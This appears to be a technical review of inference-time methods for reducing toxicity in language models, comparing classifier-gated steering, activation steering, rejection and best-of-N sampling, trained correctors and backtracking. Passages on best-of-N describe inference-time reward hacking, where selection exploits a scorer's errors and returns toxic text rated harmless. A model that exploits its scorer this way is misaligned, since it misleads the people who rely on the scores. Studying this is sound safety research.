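With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With a rate of 5%, it is 64%. The chance also rises with length, and at 1% per step it reaches 63% for a 100-token answer. This is probably part of why the largest classifier in the study by Li and colleagues flagged so many harmless answers when it ran after every token.

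Real checks are not independent, because successive prefixes are almost identical. The tenth check covers the same words as the ninth plus one more. If a harmless identity term raises the score at one step, it is still in the prefix at the next. False alarms therefore tend to come in runs, which changes how they are distributed over continuations:

| Pattern of false alarms, with an average rate of 1% per step | Continuations of 20 steps with at least one |
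|---|---|
| Independent at every step | 18% |
| In four separate blocks of five steps | 4% |
| All 20 steps or none | 1% |

Each row has the same expected number of false alarms, 0.2 per continuation. If the false alarms are independent, many texts receive a single needless correction. If they are perfectly correlated, 99 texts in 100 have no false alarms, and the gate steers the remaining one at all 20 steps.

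Correlated errors thus affect fewer texts but affect each one more severely. The affected texts also aren't random. If a classifier reacts to a dialect or an identity term, an average false-alarm rate of 1% may be close to 0% for most writing and very high for writing by or about one group. For that group, the gate behaves almost like always-on steering. Researchers would normally report the average rate, which doesn't show this difference.

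A classifier's misses are correlated across steps. Suppose it checks an insult three times, with an 80% chance of detecting it each time. If the checks are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), but if they succeed or fail together, the insult escapes 20% of the time, as with a single check. A classifier that can't detect condescension will probably score it low at every step, so checking more often adds little protection.

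### What a hard cut-off discards

A gate with a threshold of 0.005 triggers a correction at a score of 0.0051 but not at 0.0049, although the two are almost equal. Neither 0.0001 nor 0.0049 triggers one, although they differ by a factor of 49. Scores of 0.0051 and 0.9 trigger the same correction, unless the correction takes the score into account.

*Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared toxicity penalties with and without a threshold. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, with the 20 most likely tokens as candidates at each step. The penalty without a threshold lowered a token's log-probability in proportion to its toxicity scores. The other penalty was zero up to a threshold, which was set separately for each user from answers that the user had accepted before. Above the threshold, it rose with the square of the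 log-ratio between the score and the threshold, so scores just above the threshold were penalised only slightly.

The aim was to match each user's tolerance, and the measure was how far the new answer's toxicity scores were from those of an answer the user had accepted. The always-on penalty reduced this distance by 21.0% on average and could affect about 78% of prompts. The penalty with a threshold reduced it by 14.8% on average, roughly 70% as much, but could affect about 13% of prompts. It also made fewer answers worse, 11% compared with 31%.

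The missing 30% gives only a rough idea of what a cut-off discards, because the two penalties also have different shapes above the threshold. The thresholded rule missed many small improvements at the scores it ignored. It also avoided some unwanted changes, since the always-on penalty sometimes cleaned up answers for users who had no objection to blunt language. The exact percentages are uncertain because the thesis used automatic scores throughout and the thresholded penalty affected only 78 of the 600 test prompts.

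### Waiting for several flags

A gate can also reduce false alarms by pooling the scores of several tokens. Li and colleagues' Delay-k rule acts only after k tokens have been flagged, so with k = 1 it is an ordinary gate. With a larger k, a single odd score no longer triggers the rule, but it reacts later and can miss short passages.

The following figures assume independent errors, a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80% for each toxic token.

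| Flags required | False alarm in 20 harmless steps | Detects a two-token insult | Detects a ten-token passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0% | over 99.9% |

For a ten-token passage, requiring three flags removes nearly all false alarms and barely reduces detection. But a two-token insult can then be detected only if an earlier false alarm adds the third flag.

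In the experiments by Li and colleagues, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 as k increased, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. This is a good trade-off, but harmful answers in their data average more than 400 words, and about a third of the words are labeled harmful, so waiting for even ten flags uses up only a small part of an answer. A 20-token continuation from GPT-2, where the toxic part may be a single word, leaves much less room to wait.

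Runs of false alarms also weaken delay-k, which filters out isolated errors but does little about a classifier's persistent biases. If a harmless identity term keeps the score high for five steps in a row, the run satisfies any requirement of five or fewer flags. Requiring flags from separate parts of the text may help, but it would delay the reaction further.

Pooling token scores by taking the maximum suits single offensive words, while averaging suits hostility spread thinly over a sentence. Suppose one 20-token text has a single token scoring 0.9 and the rest scoring 0.05, and in another every token scores 0.3. The first has a maximum of 0.9 and an average of about 0.09, while both figures are 0.3 for the second. A threshold of 0.5 on the maximum flags only the first text, and a threshold of 0.2 on the average flags only the second. Li and colleagues use the maximum in training to link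 token scores to the verdict on the whole answer. Fang and colleagues use it to select features, on the grounds that keywords or short phrases often trigger the risk.

Any delay has an additional drawback when the gate steers. A monitor that stops an answer after three flagged tokens can withhold the whole answer if the user hasn't seen it yet. When a steering gate waits for a third flag, the first two flagged tokens are already in the text and influence every token that follows. The gate can remove them only by going back and generating that part again.

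## When does a per-token gate work well?

In several later experiments, a per-token gate removed about as much toxicity as always-on steering, or more, and damaged the text less. Kim and Cho's results contrast most directly with the 2022 result, because their gate used the same threshold (0.005) and, in one test, a closely related correction.

### The same threshold, a different outcome

Kim and Cho fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to write restaurant reviews, emotional tweets and news on 13 topics, then generated 1,000 texts per topic. Their gate is a published toxicity classifier built on RoBERTa, a neural network for analysing text.

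The gate has been tested with PPLM, on which UDDIA builds, and with two other detoxifiers, DExperts and GeDi. DExperts adds the predictions of a model trained on non-toxic text and subtracts those of a model trained on toxic text. GeDi reweights the candidate tokens using one small model trained on both kinds of text.

| Detoxifier | Toxic texts, always on | Toxic texts, gated | Perplexity, always on | Perplexity, gated |
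|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | 0.05% | 0.05% | 43.9 | 7.91 |
| PPLM | 0.58% | 0.62% | 30.04 | 8.73 |
| GeDi | 0.03% | 0.03% | 7.89 | 7.90 |

Without steering, 1.85% of the texts were toxic and perplexity was 7.89. In 13,000 texts, the difference between 0.58% and 0.62% is about five texts, so the gate barely weakened the detoxification.

The perplexity figures are somewhat biased in the gate's favour, because Kim and Cho computed them with the same model that wrote the texts, and that model assigns high probability to its own unaltered writing. But the gate also improved scores from a separate grammar classifier. The average score for DExperts rose from 41.54 to 84.33 out of 100 with the gate, compared with 84.57 for unsteered GPT-2.

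Much of the improvement reflects how badly two of the always-on versions did. One always-on PPLM sample on the topic of anger broke down into isolated letters. Always-on GeDi had barely affected perplexity, and the gate improved its relevance instead. On anger, the most toxic topic, the share of GeDi's texts that matched the topic rose from 44% with always-on steering to 60% with the gate, while toxicity still rounded to zero.

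The running times give a rough idea of how often the gate fired. GPT-2 alone took 99 seconds to write 100 texts of 100 tokens. A large version of DExperts took 960 seconds when it was always on and 210 seconds with the gate. A small version took 297 seconds always on and 192 with the gate. If the gate fired equally often with both versions, these times imply that it fired at about 3% of the steps and that the classifier took nearly as long to run as GPT-2.

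Kim and Cho also varied the threshold, using GeDi:

| Gate threshold | Toxic texts | Texts on topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36% | 71.66% | 7.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.26% | 71.85% | 7.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.15% | 71.69% | 7.82 |
| 0.005 | 0.03% | 71.12% | 7.90 |

Even at a threshold of 0.5, the gate removed four fifths of the toxicity. Lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.005 cut the number of toxic texts from about 20 to 4. Kim and Cho explain that such low thresholds are useful because their classifier's scores are heavily skewed. They chose 0.005 because it matched the toxicity of always-on GeDi, so tuning partly explains the match for GeDi. They then applied the same value to DExperts and PPLM, which makes those two results more convincing.

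The sweep is weak evidence about how much a low threshold raises perplexity. GeDi's perplexity was 7.89 even when it was always on, so the last column would have stayed flat however often the gate fired. A sweep with DExperts or PPLM would have been more informative.

### What human raters found

The human ratings come from a second experiment, in which Kim and Cho prompted GPT-2 Large with examples instead of fine-tuning it. They compared GeDi with DisCup, which steers the model with learned artificial prompt tokens. Ten raters each judged 26 texts from each system.

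| System | Rated toxic | Rated on topic | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 4.23% | 76.15% | 3.62 |
| GeDi, always on | 1.15% | 65.77% | 3.73 |
| GeDi, gated | 1.15% | 75.77% | 3.57 |
| DisCup, always on | 1.54% | 70.77% | 3.56 |
| DisCup, gated | 2.69% | 76.54% | 3.69 |

With gating, DisCup's toxic share rose from 1.54% to 2.69%, or from four judgements to seven. Chance could easily produce that difference, but there are too few toxic texts to rule out a real increase of the same size. Reliably detecting a difference like this would take roughly 2,500 judgements per system.

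The raters confirmed that gating keeps texts on topic, but not that it generally improves fluency, since their fluency scores fell slightly for GeDi and rose slightly for DisCup. They did not rate texts from DExperts or PPLM, the methods with the largest improvements in perplexity.

A gate mainly restores the behaviour of the unsteered model. Always-on DisCup had a lower perplexity than the unsteered GPT-2 Large (43.68 against 55.63), and gating it raised perplexity to 57.44.

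### A gate on Mistral-7B

Singh and colleagues tested a gate on a larger model and on much more provocative prompts. Their correction removes part of the hidden state at the last layer:

h_new = h − β · P · h

P projects h onto directions associated with toxic output, and β sets how much of that component to remove. The always-on version applies this correction at every decoding step with β = 0.5. The gated version applies it only when a logistic regression classifier, given the same hidden state, predicts that the next token is likely to be toxic.

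| Mistral-7B | Average toxicity score | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 50.39% | 7.71 |
| Always on, last layer | 31.39% | 9.19 |
| Always on, layers 15 to 31 | 32.73% | 8.49 |
| Gated, last layer | 28.60% | 8.58 |

The first column is the mean score from Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, not the share of texts that are toxic. The gated version had lower toxicity and lower perplexity than the always-on version at the same layer.

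However, it also used a larger β to make up for firing less often, and Singh and colleagues don't give the value. In a separate test, they found that toxicity fell steadily as β increased, while perplexity stayed close to its original level until β reached about 0.7. A stronger always-on correction might therefore have matched the 28.60%, perhaps at a higher perplexity. The result shows that a gate with a stronger correction worked, but not how much the gate contributed.

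The perplexity column also suggests that the gate was far from selective. The column reports perplexity on existing Wikipedia text, where almost no correction is needed, yet the gated version had nearly 60% of the always-on version's increase (0.87 out of 1.48). Either the gate fired on much harmless text or its stronger correction did considerable damage each time it fired. Spreading weaker corrections over many layers, with no gate, reduced fluency even less.

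### A gate that decides once

In its original form, CAST (conditional activation steering) makes a decision that lasts for the whole answer, although it is often described as a token-level method. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) designed it in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* to make chatbots refuse harmful requests. Like the gate of Eshraghi and colleagues, it adds a fixed vector to the hidden state. CAST starts adding this vector when the hidden state is sufficiently aligned with a second vector, which represents the condition, and continues for the rest of the answer. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, refusals by the open model Hermes 2 Pro rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts, and only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses CAST as a baseline, reports that the official software checks the condition only while the model processes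 the prompt. That works for a request that is harmful from the start, but it can't catch toxicity that first appears in the model's continuation.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, tested CAST on toxicity and compared it with their own method, DSAS. In DSAS, a small classifier at each steered layer gives every token a value g between 0 and 1, and the hidden state moves that fraction of the way towards its steered version:

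h_new = (1 − g) · h + g · steered(h)

DSAS can regulate many steering methods, including CAA (contrastive activation addition), which adds the average difference between the model's hidden states on non-toxic and toxic examples. The test prompts came from a collection designed to provoke toxic answers. The table gives each system's lowest toxicity at any strength that raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by at most 3%.

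| | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Gemma 2, 2B | Qwen 2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA, always on | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

CAST beat always-on CAA on both Qwen models but did far worse on Gemma 2, the same pattern as in the 2022 experiment. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues attribute this to CAST's switch, which stayed off for most prompts on Gemma 2, so a stronger correction couldn't help on those prompts. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since CAST also steers different layers, but rare intervention would also explain why CAST left Gemma 2's perplexity and MMLU accuracy almost unchanged.

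### Why gated steering needs more strength

The comparison of CAA with and without DSAS is the best available evidence for selective steering, because both versions apply the same correction, each at its own best strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues made the same comparison for two other steering methods. DSAS lowered toxicity in all nine combinations of method and model.

DSAS's advantage depends on raising the steering strength. At equal strength, DSAS made the output slightly more toxic, because it steers some tokens less. For example, always-on LinEAS, one of the other methods, had a toxicity of 6.5% on Gemma 2 at its normal strength. With DSAS, toxicity was 7.8% at twice that strength and 2.3% at the best strength within the same limits on perplexity and MMLU. A researcher who stopped at twice the normal strength might have concluded that selective steering doesn't work.

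Twice the normal strength may have been too weak because LinEAS learns its correction from the average hidden state of each sentence, where a few toxic tokens mix with many harmless ones. The tokens that DSAS selects are more toxic than these averages, so they need to be moved further. In Gemma 2, the distance between toxic and non-toxic tokens was 2.84 times the distance between the sentence averages.

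DSAS achieves this with a fairly crude detector, trained on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The detector was 76% to 80% accurate on new comments. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also tested it on the SemEval posts in which people had marked the toxic words. It ranked a marked token above an unmarked one from the same post 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A gradual gate can tolerate such errors better than a hard one. When the researchers added noise to the training data until the detector was useless, its output settled around 0.5, and DSAS behaved like always-on steering at half strength. A hard gate with a useless detector may stay off, as CAST mostly did on Gemma 2. This evidence supports steering harmless tokens less, but it doesn't show that a fixed threshold is a good way to do this.

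The time savings that Kim and Cho found don't carry over to these methods. Adding a vector to a hidden state takes very little compute, so skipping it saves little time. Generation was about 2% to 6% slower with DSAS than with CAA alone.

### Choosing neurons as well as moments

CAST and DSAS decide when to steer, but then apply the correction to the whole hidden state. GAPS, the method of Fereidouni and colleagues, also decides which of its numbers, or neurons, to change. It adds two tests for each neuron:

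1. Before generation, it discards neurons whose values don't reliably differ between toxic and non-toxic examples.
2. At every step, it steers a remaining neuron only if its current value is more typical of toxic text than of non-toxic text.

The second test fits a bell curve to a neuron's values in each kind of text and checks which curve is higher at the current value. The method can run on top of either CAST or DSAS. Fereidouni and colleagues tested both combinations on 500 toxic prompts, with ten continuations each. They set the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as in the DSAS study, but scored MMLU by the probability of the correct answer.

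| Toxic continuations | Gemma-3, 4B | Qwen-3, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

The table leaves out always-on steering, but their graphs show that CAST and DSAS had lower perplexity than always-on steering at the same toxicity on both models. CAST worked on the Gemma model here, though it did not in the DSAS study. The two studies used different Gemma models, and Fereidouni and colleagues describe a version of CAST that checks the condition again at every step, which may have helped.

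In a separate task, however, where the models had to avoid a subject such as babies or football, strong gated steering with CAST lowered Qwen-3's MMLU scores more than strong always-on steering did.

The 0.48% somewhat overstates how well the method works, since Fereidouni and colleagues tuned the first test's cut-off on the same model and task. But the worst cut-off they tried still gave 0.70%, far below DSAS alone. Most of the gain came from the second test. On Qwen-3 with DSAS, that test alone did better than the full method (1.86% against 2.32%). GAPS seems to work by making each correction less disruptive, so the corrections can be stronger.

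### How the experiments differ

| Gate | What it reads | Prompts | Compared with always-on steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDDIA's toxicity gate | Average of GPT-2's hidden states over all tokens so far | Harmless half-sentences | Much more toxic, somewhat more fluent |
| GTA | The text itself, with the candidate token | Topic labels | Equally toxic, often far more fluent |
| Gated projection on Mistral-7B | Hidden state just before the next token | Provocative half-sentences | Slightly less toxic and more fluent, with a stronger correction |
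| CAST on engineered prompts | Hidden states in early layers | Provocative requests | Less toxic on two models, much more toxic on one |
| DSAS | Each token's hidden state at every steered layer | Provocative requests | Less toxic on all three models, at its best strength |

The most likely reason the 2022 result differs from Kim and Cho's is the quality of the gate's signal. RoBERTa takes the words as input, and the whole model was fine-tuned to recognise toxicity, while UDDIA's classifier has only a single layer.

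The perplexity figures give this some support. In Kim and Cho's test of PPLM, the gate eliminated 96% of the rise in perplexity from always-on steering, and toxicity stayed almost the same. In the 2022 experiment, the gate eliminated less than half of the rise, assuming unsteered GPT-2 Large had about the same perplexity as in Yang and colleagues' main test. The gated method apparently changed a lot of text and still missed much of the toxicity, as one would expect from a classifier that ranks the steps poorly. But it could also repeat its update within a step, so a few large corrections might have produced the same perplexity.

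A per-token gate may work well when the correction is strong. Always-on DExperts and GeDi removed 97% to 98% of the toxicity in Kim and Cho's test, so a single late intervention may be enough to block an offensive word. A weaker correction may need to act over several steps, and a gate that activates late leaves fewer of them. Strength can't be the whole explanation, because the gate also preserved nearly all of PPLM's effect, even though PPLM removed only about two thirds of the toxicity.

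The DSAS results suggest that the 2022 gate may also have needed a stronger correction than always-on steering did. Yang and colleagues report only one strength for the gate, so this is a conjecture. Extra strength doesn't help if the correction barely works. On GPT-2 Medium, the always-on projection used by Singh and colleagues lowered toxicity only from 54.25% to 53.93%, and no gate could have improved much on that.

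Kim and Cho had an easier task because there was less toxicity to remove. With the 2022 gate, 14.3% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation out of five, so at least 2.9% of all continuations were toxic, more than the 1.85% in Kim and Cho's unsteered text. Still, the low base rate alone probably doesn't explain why their gate worked, because it also worked on anger, where unsteered texts were toxic far more often.

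A per-token gate may do better on hostile prompts. If the prompt already looks toxic, a gate that reads the prefix can fire from the first step and act much like always-on steering, which may have helped the gates on Mistral-7B, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3. The 2022 prompts were harmless, so the gate had to detect a change partway through a sentence. However, Kim and Cho's prompts were also harmless, and their gate still worked.

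A gate can look better than it is if it makes the same mistakes as the judge, the classifier used to evaluate the output. Suppose that 100 texts would be toxic without steering, and that both classifiers miss the same 20. The gate corrects the other 80, the judge flags none of the 100, and the gate appears perfect. Always-on steering might also have fixed 15 of the 20 missed texts, but the judge's scores would not show the improvement.

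Kim and Cho's human ratings are weak evidence of a problem of this kind. The raters found 2.69% of the gated DisCup texts toxic, while Perspective flagged 0.39%. But they also found more of the unsteered GPT-2 texts toxic than Perspective did (4.23% against 1.00%), and the numbers are too small to tell whether the gate widened the gap. Shared mistakes can't easily explain the 2022 failure. UDDIA's classifier was trained on Jigsaw's comments and Jigsaw's own service scored the output, so any overlap should have made the gate look better.

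### An experiment that would decide

None of these studies changes one condition at a time. A decisive experiment would start from the 2022 set-up, with GPT-2 Large, the same prompts and UDDIA's correction, and add an unsteered baseline. It would then compare:

- always-on steering at several strengths
- UDDIA's gate at several strengths and thresholds, from one that nearly always fires to one that almost never does
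- the same gate with the RoBERTa classifier in place of UDDIA's own
- the same gate with a classifier trained to predict future toxicity
- a gate that fires at random, as often as each of the others

The comparison with a random gate matters because any gate reduces total steering. If a real gate does no better than a random one that fires equally often, its classifier contributes nothing. Researchers would also need to keep the number of updates per step constant and record the score before every toxic phrase. They should run each version with and without redo.

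The results would be curves of toxicity against fluency. If the RoBERTa gate matched always-on steering with the same correction, the problem was the 2022 classifier. If only the classifier for future toxicity matched it, the original gate was firing too late. If UDDIA's own gate matched it at a higher strength, the problem was the original strength setting. If every gate fell short at every strength, steering at harmless-looking steps would help in a way that none of these classifiers can detect.

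The test would need nearly 7,000 prompts for each version, compared with 1,000 in the original 2022 test, to distinguish a toxicity probability of 4% from one of 5%. The judge should be a classifier trained on different data from the gate's, and human raters should read a sample that includes texts both classifiers passed. The prompts should include hostile openings, ordinary requests and harmless half-sentences, because a gate may do worse than the alternative on one kind of text and better on another.

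## What does correcting the whole sequence gain, and what does it cost?

Sequence-level correction has two advantages over a per-token gate. The classifier scores the complete meaning, and the system can still change the first word. For example, if a per-token gate fires at "nap" in "Your speech was a great help to everyone who needed a nap", it can only replace that word, whereas sequence-level correction can discard the sentence and write another one about the speech.

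Waiting for the whole sequence also suits the classifier, because most toxicity classifiers were trained on complete comments. They still make errors on finished text, and those errors limit how well every procedure below can work.

### Rejecting a draft and trying again

In rejection sampling, the model writes a complete draft and the classifier scores its toxicity. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system discards the draft and the model starts again from the prompt. If the classifier is imperfect, some toxic drafts get through.

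Suppose that 30% of drafts are toxic, and that the classifier misses 20% of the toxic ones and rejects 5% of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 drafts, 300 are toxic and 60 of those pass. The other 700 are harmless and 665 of them pass. So 60 of the 725 accepted texts, or about 8%, are toxic. In general,

toxic share of accepted texts = π × m / [π × m + (1 − π) × (1 − f)]

where π is the share of toxic drafts, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. The number of tries doesn't appear in the formula. Allowing more tries only makes it likelier that some draft passes:

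| Drafts allowed | Toxic texts, if the system keeps the last draft when none passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 9.9% |
| 5 | 8.4% |
| No limit | 8.3% |

This takes an average of only 1.4 drafts per text. Hostile prompts take more drafts and give worse results: if 90% of the drafts for a prompt are toxic, the same classifier leaves 65% of the accepted texts toxic, after 3.6 drafts on average. Such prompts may not be apparent from the overall rate of toxic drafts. Suppose the 30% overall rate comes from a third of prompts that produce toxic drafts 90% of the time, while the rest never do. The final toxic share is then 22% instead of 8%, because the system has to return a text for the hostile prompts too.

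Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same ceiling in programming, where tests serve as the classifier. They drew 200 programs per task and counted a wrong program that passed the tests as a loss. Even with no penalty for extra attempts, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Harder tasks need more attempts, and a program that passes the tests on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. The same is probably true of hostile prompts.

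### Keeping the least toxic of several drafts

In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N complete drafts, the classifier scores them, and the system returns the one with the lowest toxicity score. This requires no threshold, and the scores don't need to be calibrated because only their ranking matters. If 30% of drafts are toxic and the ranking is perfect, the system returns a toxic draft only when every draft is toxic. With four drafts, the chance of that is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%.

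With an imperfect ranking, extra drafts can do harm. Suppose that 29% of drafts are toxic in ways the classifier recognises, and another 1% are insults so politely worded that they score lower than any harmless text. The system returns a polite insult whenever there is one among the N drafts, and a recognisable one only if it has nothing else:

P(toxic) = 1 − 0.99^N + 0.29^N

| Drafts | Chance of a toxic result |
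|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 4.6% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 100 | 63% |

Using four drafts greatly reduces toxicity, but with a hundred the result is toxic twice as often as with one. The example is extreme because the misjudged texts get the lowest scores. If their scores were spread like those of the harmless texts, toxicity would level off at about 1.4%.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under common conditions, true quality either keeps moving in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. This makes the best N easy to find, given trustworthy judgements of a sample of texts to tune it on. A softer version of the method picks a draft at random but favours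 those with better scores, so it relies less on the extremes of the scale.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical value. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell while the scorer's rating of the chosen answers stayed high. They also derive a limit for any method that can only sample texts and score them. In the worst case, the result falls short of the ideal by at least

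¼ × √(C × ε²)

where ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the model's drafts, and C measures how rare the wanted texts are. For harmless text, C is one divided by the share of drafts that are harmless. The proof covers values of C from 16 upwards, so it applies when at most one draft in 16 is harmless. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same rise and fall, along with a more pessimistic way of scoring that kept improving as N increased.

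The direct evidence on harmful text is more limited. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test where a harmlessness scorer chose among a chatbot's answers to 1,024 prompts. The win rate, judged by GPT-4o, was 52.7% with four candidates and 51.1% with sixteen. The drop fits the theory, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

Saglam and Kalogerias report a more informative result. Their method keeps adjusting the prompt until Perspective's toxicity score is low enough, so it also searches for text that this particular classifier scores as less toxic. On GPT-2 Large, average maximum toxicity by Perspective's scores was 0.156, 25% lower than the 0.209 for the token-level method RAD at almost the same perplexity. When Detoxify, a classifier not used in the search, scored the same continuations, the figures were 0.114 and 0.121, a difference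 of only 6%. The advantage by Detoxify's scores was also small on Llama 3.1 8B (0.123 against 0.127), but clearer on Gemma 2 and Qwen3.

### Rewriting with a trained corrector

Resampling throws away the good parts of a draft along with the bad. In *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) instead give the draft to a second model, the corrector, which writes a new version. In their toxicity experiment, both models were copies of GPT-2 Large, and the corrector could revise its own output, for up to three corrections in all.

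Training the corrector needs no human rewrites:

1. The first model writes several continuations for each training prompt, and Perspective scores them.
2. The software pairs continuations of the same prompt, one more toxic than the other.
3. The corrector learns to turn the more toxic text of each pair into the less toxic one.
4. The corrector's own rewrites join the collection, and the process repeats.

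The software draws a pair for training with a probability proportional to

exp(α × improvement + β × similarity)

so the corrector learns mostly from pairs in which a small change of wording made a large difference to the score. That encourages it to leave the rest of the draft alone.

Correcting the whole sequence lowered the probability of toxicity from 52.0% to 2.6% on 10,000 non-toxic prompts with 25 continuations each. Perplexity rose only from 11.31 to 11.81, and the wording became slightly less varied. In a similar test with the same starting figure, UDDIA's detoxifier, with always-on steering and redo, reached 18.9%. The corrector also lowered the toxicity of drafts from GPT-3, a much larger model it had never trained with, from 0.182 to 0.025.

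No classifier runs during generation in this experiment. The corrector rewrites every draft, toxic or not, so a classifier can't miss a toxic draft and leave it unchanged. This makes it the sequence-level counterpart of always-on steering. Classifier errors still affect the corrector through training, because it learned which changes lower a Perspective score. Perspective also scored the results, so the 2.6% is probably too low. Adding Perspective at run time, to identify which kind of toxicity the corrector should reduce, lowered the figure to 2.0%.

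Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrite training data instead of live output, so nobody is waiting and they can afford several rewrites of each text. They keep the rewrite with the highest value of

λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original

The second term stops a bland, unrelated sentence from ranking first. A system that picks the least toxic of several live drafts could use a similar term for relevance to the prompt. Further training on the cleaned text lowered GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability from 0.42 to 0.18. Detoxify both ranked the rewrites and measured the result, so these figures have the same weakness as those for Self-Correct.

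### Asking the model to revise its own text

A model that follows instructions can correct its own text. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked the open chat model Zephyr-7B to revise its text over ten rounds. Each round added a general instruction that didn't point out any particular fault. All the earlier drafts stayed in the conversation, and no classifier decided which draft was best or when to stop.

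Toxicity fell and then levelled off within six rounds of revision on average. The instructions moved the model's hidden states away from a direction associated with toxicity. The model's answers also varied less from round to round, so later revisions changed little.

Toxicity can level off above zero. If the model doesn't treat a condescending remark as a fault, it may keep the remark in every revision, and the result will look as stable as if the remark had been removed. Earlier rounds of correction also gave no lasting protection. When the researchers inserted instructions to be immoral at rounds 2, 5 and 8, the model's hidden states moved sharply towards toxicity each time.

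### Choosing one segment at a time

Correcting whole drafts takes much more computation as texts get longer. Suppose a text has ten sentences and each has a 70% chance of being harmless, whatever the others contain. Only 2.8% of drafts are harmless throughout, so even with a perfect classifier, rejection sampling needs about 35 drafts, or 350 sentences. Redrawing each sentence as soon as it fails takes about 14 sentences in total. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) finds similar exponential growth for best-of-N in a simplified model where a text's score is the sum of separate scores for its parts.

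Segment-level methods exploit this by correcting a phrase or a block of tokens at a time. The system in Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, known as CARDS, chooses the boundaries by measuring how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p(x | prefix) × log p(x | prefix)

A model's uncertainty, H, tends to be low in the middle of a phrase and high at the start of the next one, so a segment ends when H passes a threshold. A scorer built for complete answers then rates the text so far, and the system either keeps the new segment permanently or draws another. Ratings of these segments tracked the ratings of the complete answers more closely than the alternatives did, which supports the idea that a scorer trained on whole texts works better on complete phrases.

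CARDS cut decoding time by about 70% compared with existing methods. Whole-text methods waste computation on drafts they discard, while token-level methods call the scorer too often. Its experiments tested general helpfulness and safety, not toxicity in particular. A segment boundary could also fall in the wrong place in an insult like the one about the speech. If the model is uncertain just before "nap", the segment ends there, and the system has already accepted "everyone who needed a" by the time it chooses the next word.

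A simpler scheme uses blocks of fixed length. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), the model writes K candidates for the next block, and a scorer trained on unfinished text picks the best. This matched the reward of whole-text best-of-K with up to ten times fewer candidates, probably because choosing block by block covers more combinations. For example, writing four complete 20-token drafts takes 80 tokens and gives four texts to choose from. Writing four candidates for each of four five-token blocks also takes 80 tokens, but if the blocks are independent, the result is as good as the best of all 256 combinations. In practice, later words depend on earlier ones, so the gain is smaller.

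*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) presents a method that starts generating many drafts and drops the lowest-scoring ones partway through. This saves computation, but scorers are normally trained on full responses, so their scores for partial drafts can be misleading. For example, the method could drop a draft after "I hate you" when the full sentence would have been "I hate you being away so often".

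### Going back to an earlier point

With segments, an accepted phrase is final. Backtracking removes that restriction. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, propose a procedure called VGB that can either add a token or delete the last one at each move. It draws the move at random, using these weights:

- adding token x: p(x | prefix) × V(prefix + x)
- deleting the last token: V(prefix)

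V is the estimated probability of an acceptable ending, which for toxicity is one minus the future toxicity. (VGB also stays where it is half the time, for a technical reason in the proof.)

Suppose the text so far is "Your speech was a great help to everyone who needed a", and a scorer that reacts late gives it a V of 0.96. Insulting endings have a combined probability of 80% and harmless ones 20%, and the scorer correctly rates the complete sentences 0 if insulting and 1 if harmless. The weight for adding a token is then 0.20 and the weight for deleting one is 0.96, so VGB deletes a token with a probability of 83%. If the scorer had correctly given the prefix 0.20, the probability would be 50%. Overrating the prefix thus makes VGB more likely to undo the words leading up to the insult, though it may return to them several times before it settles on a different wording.

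Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a score lagging by one token can give ordinary token-by-token control no guidance, because it doesn't measure the token under consideration. The score still shows whether the previous token was a mistake, and backtracking can then remove that token.

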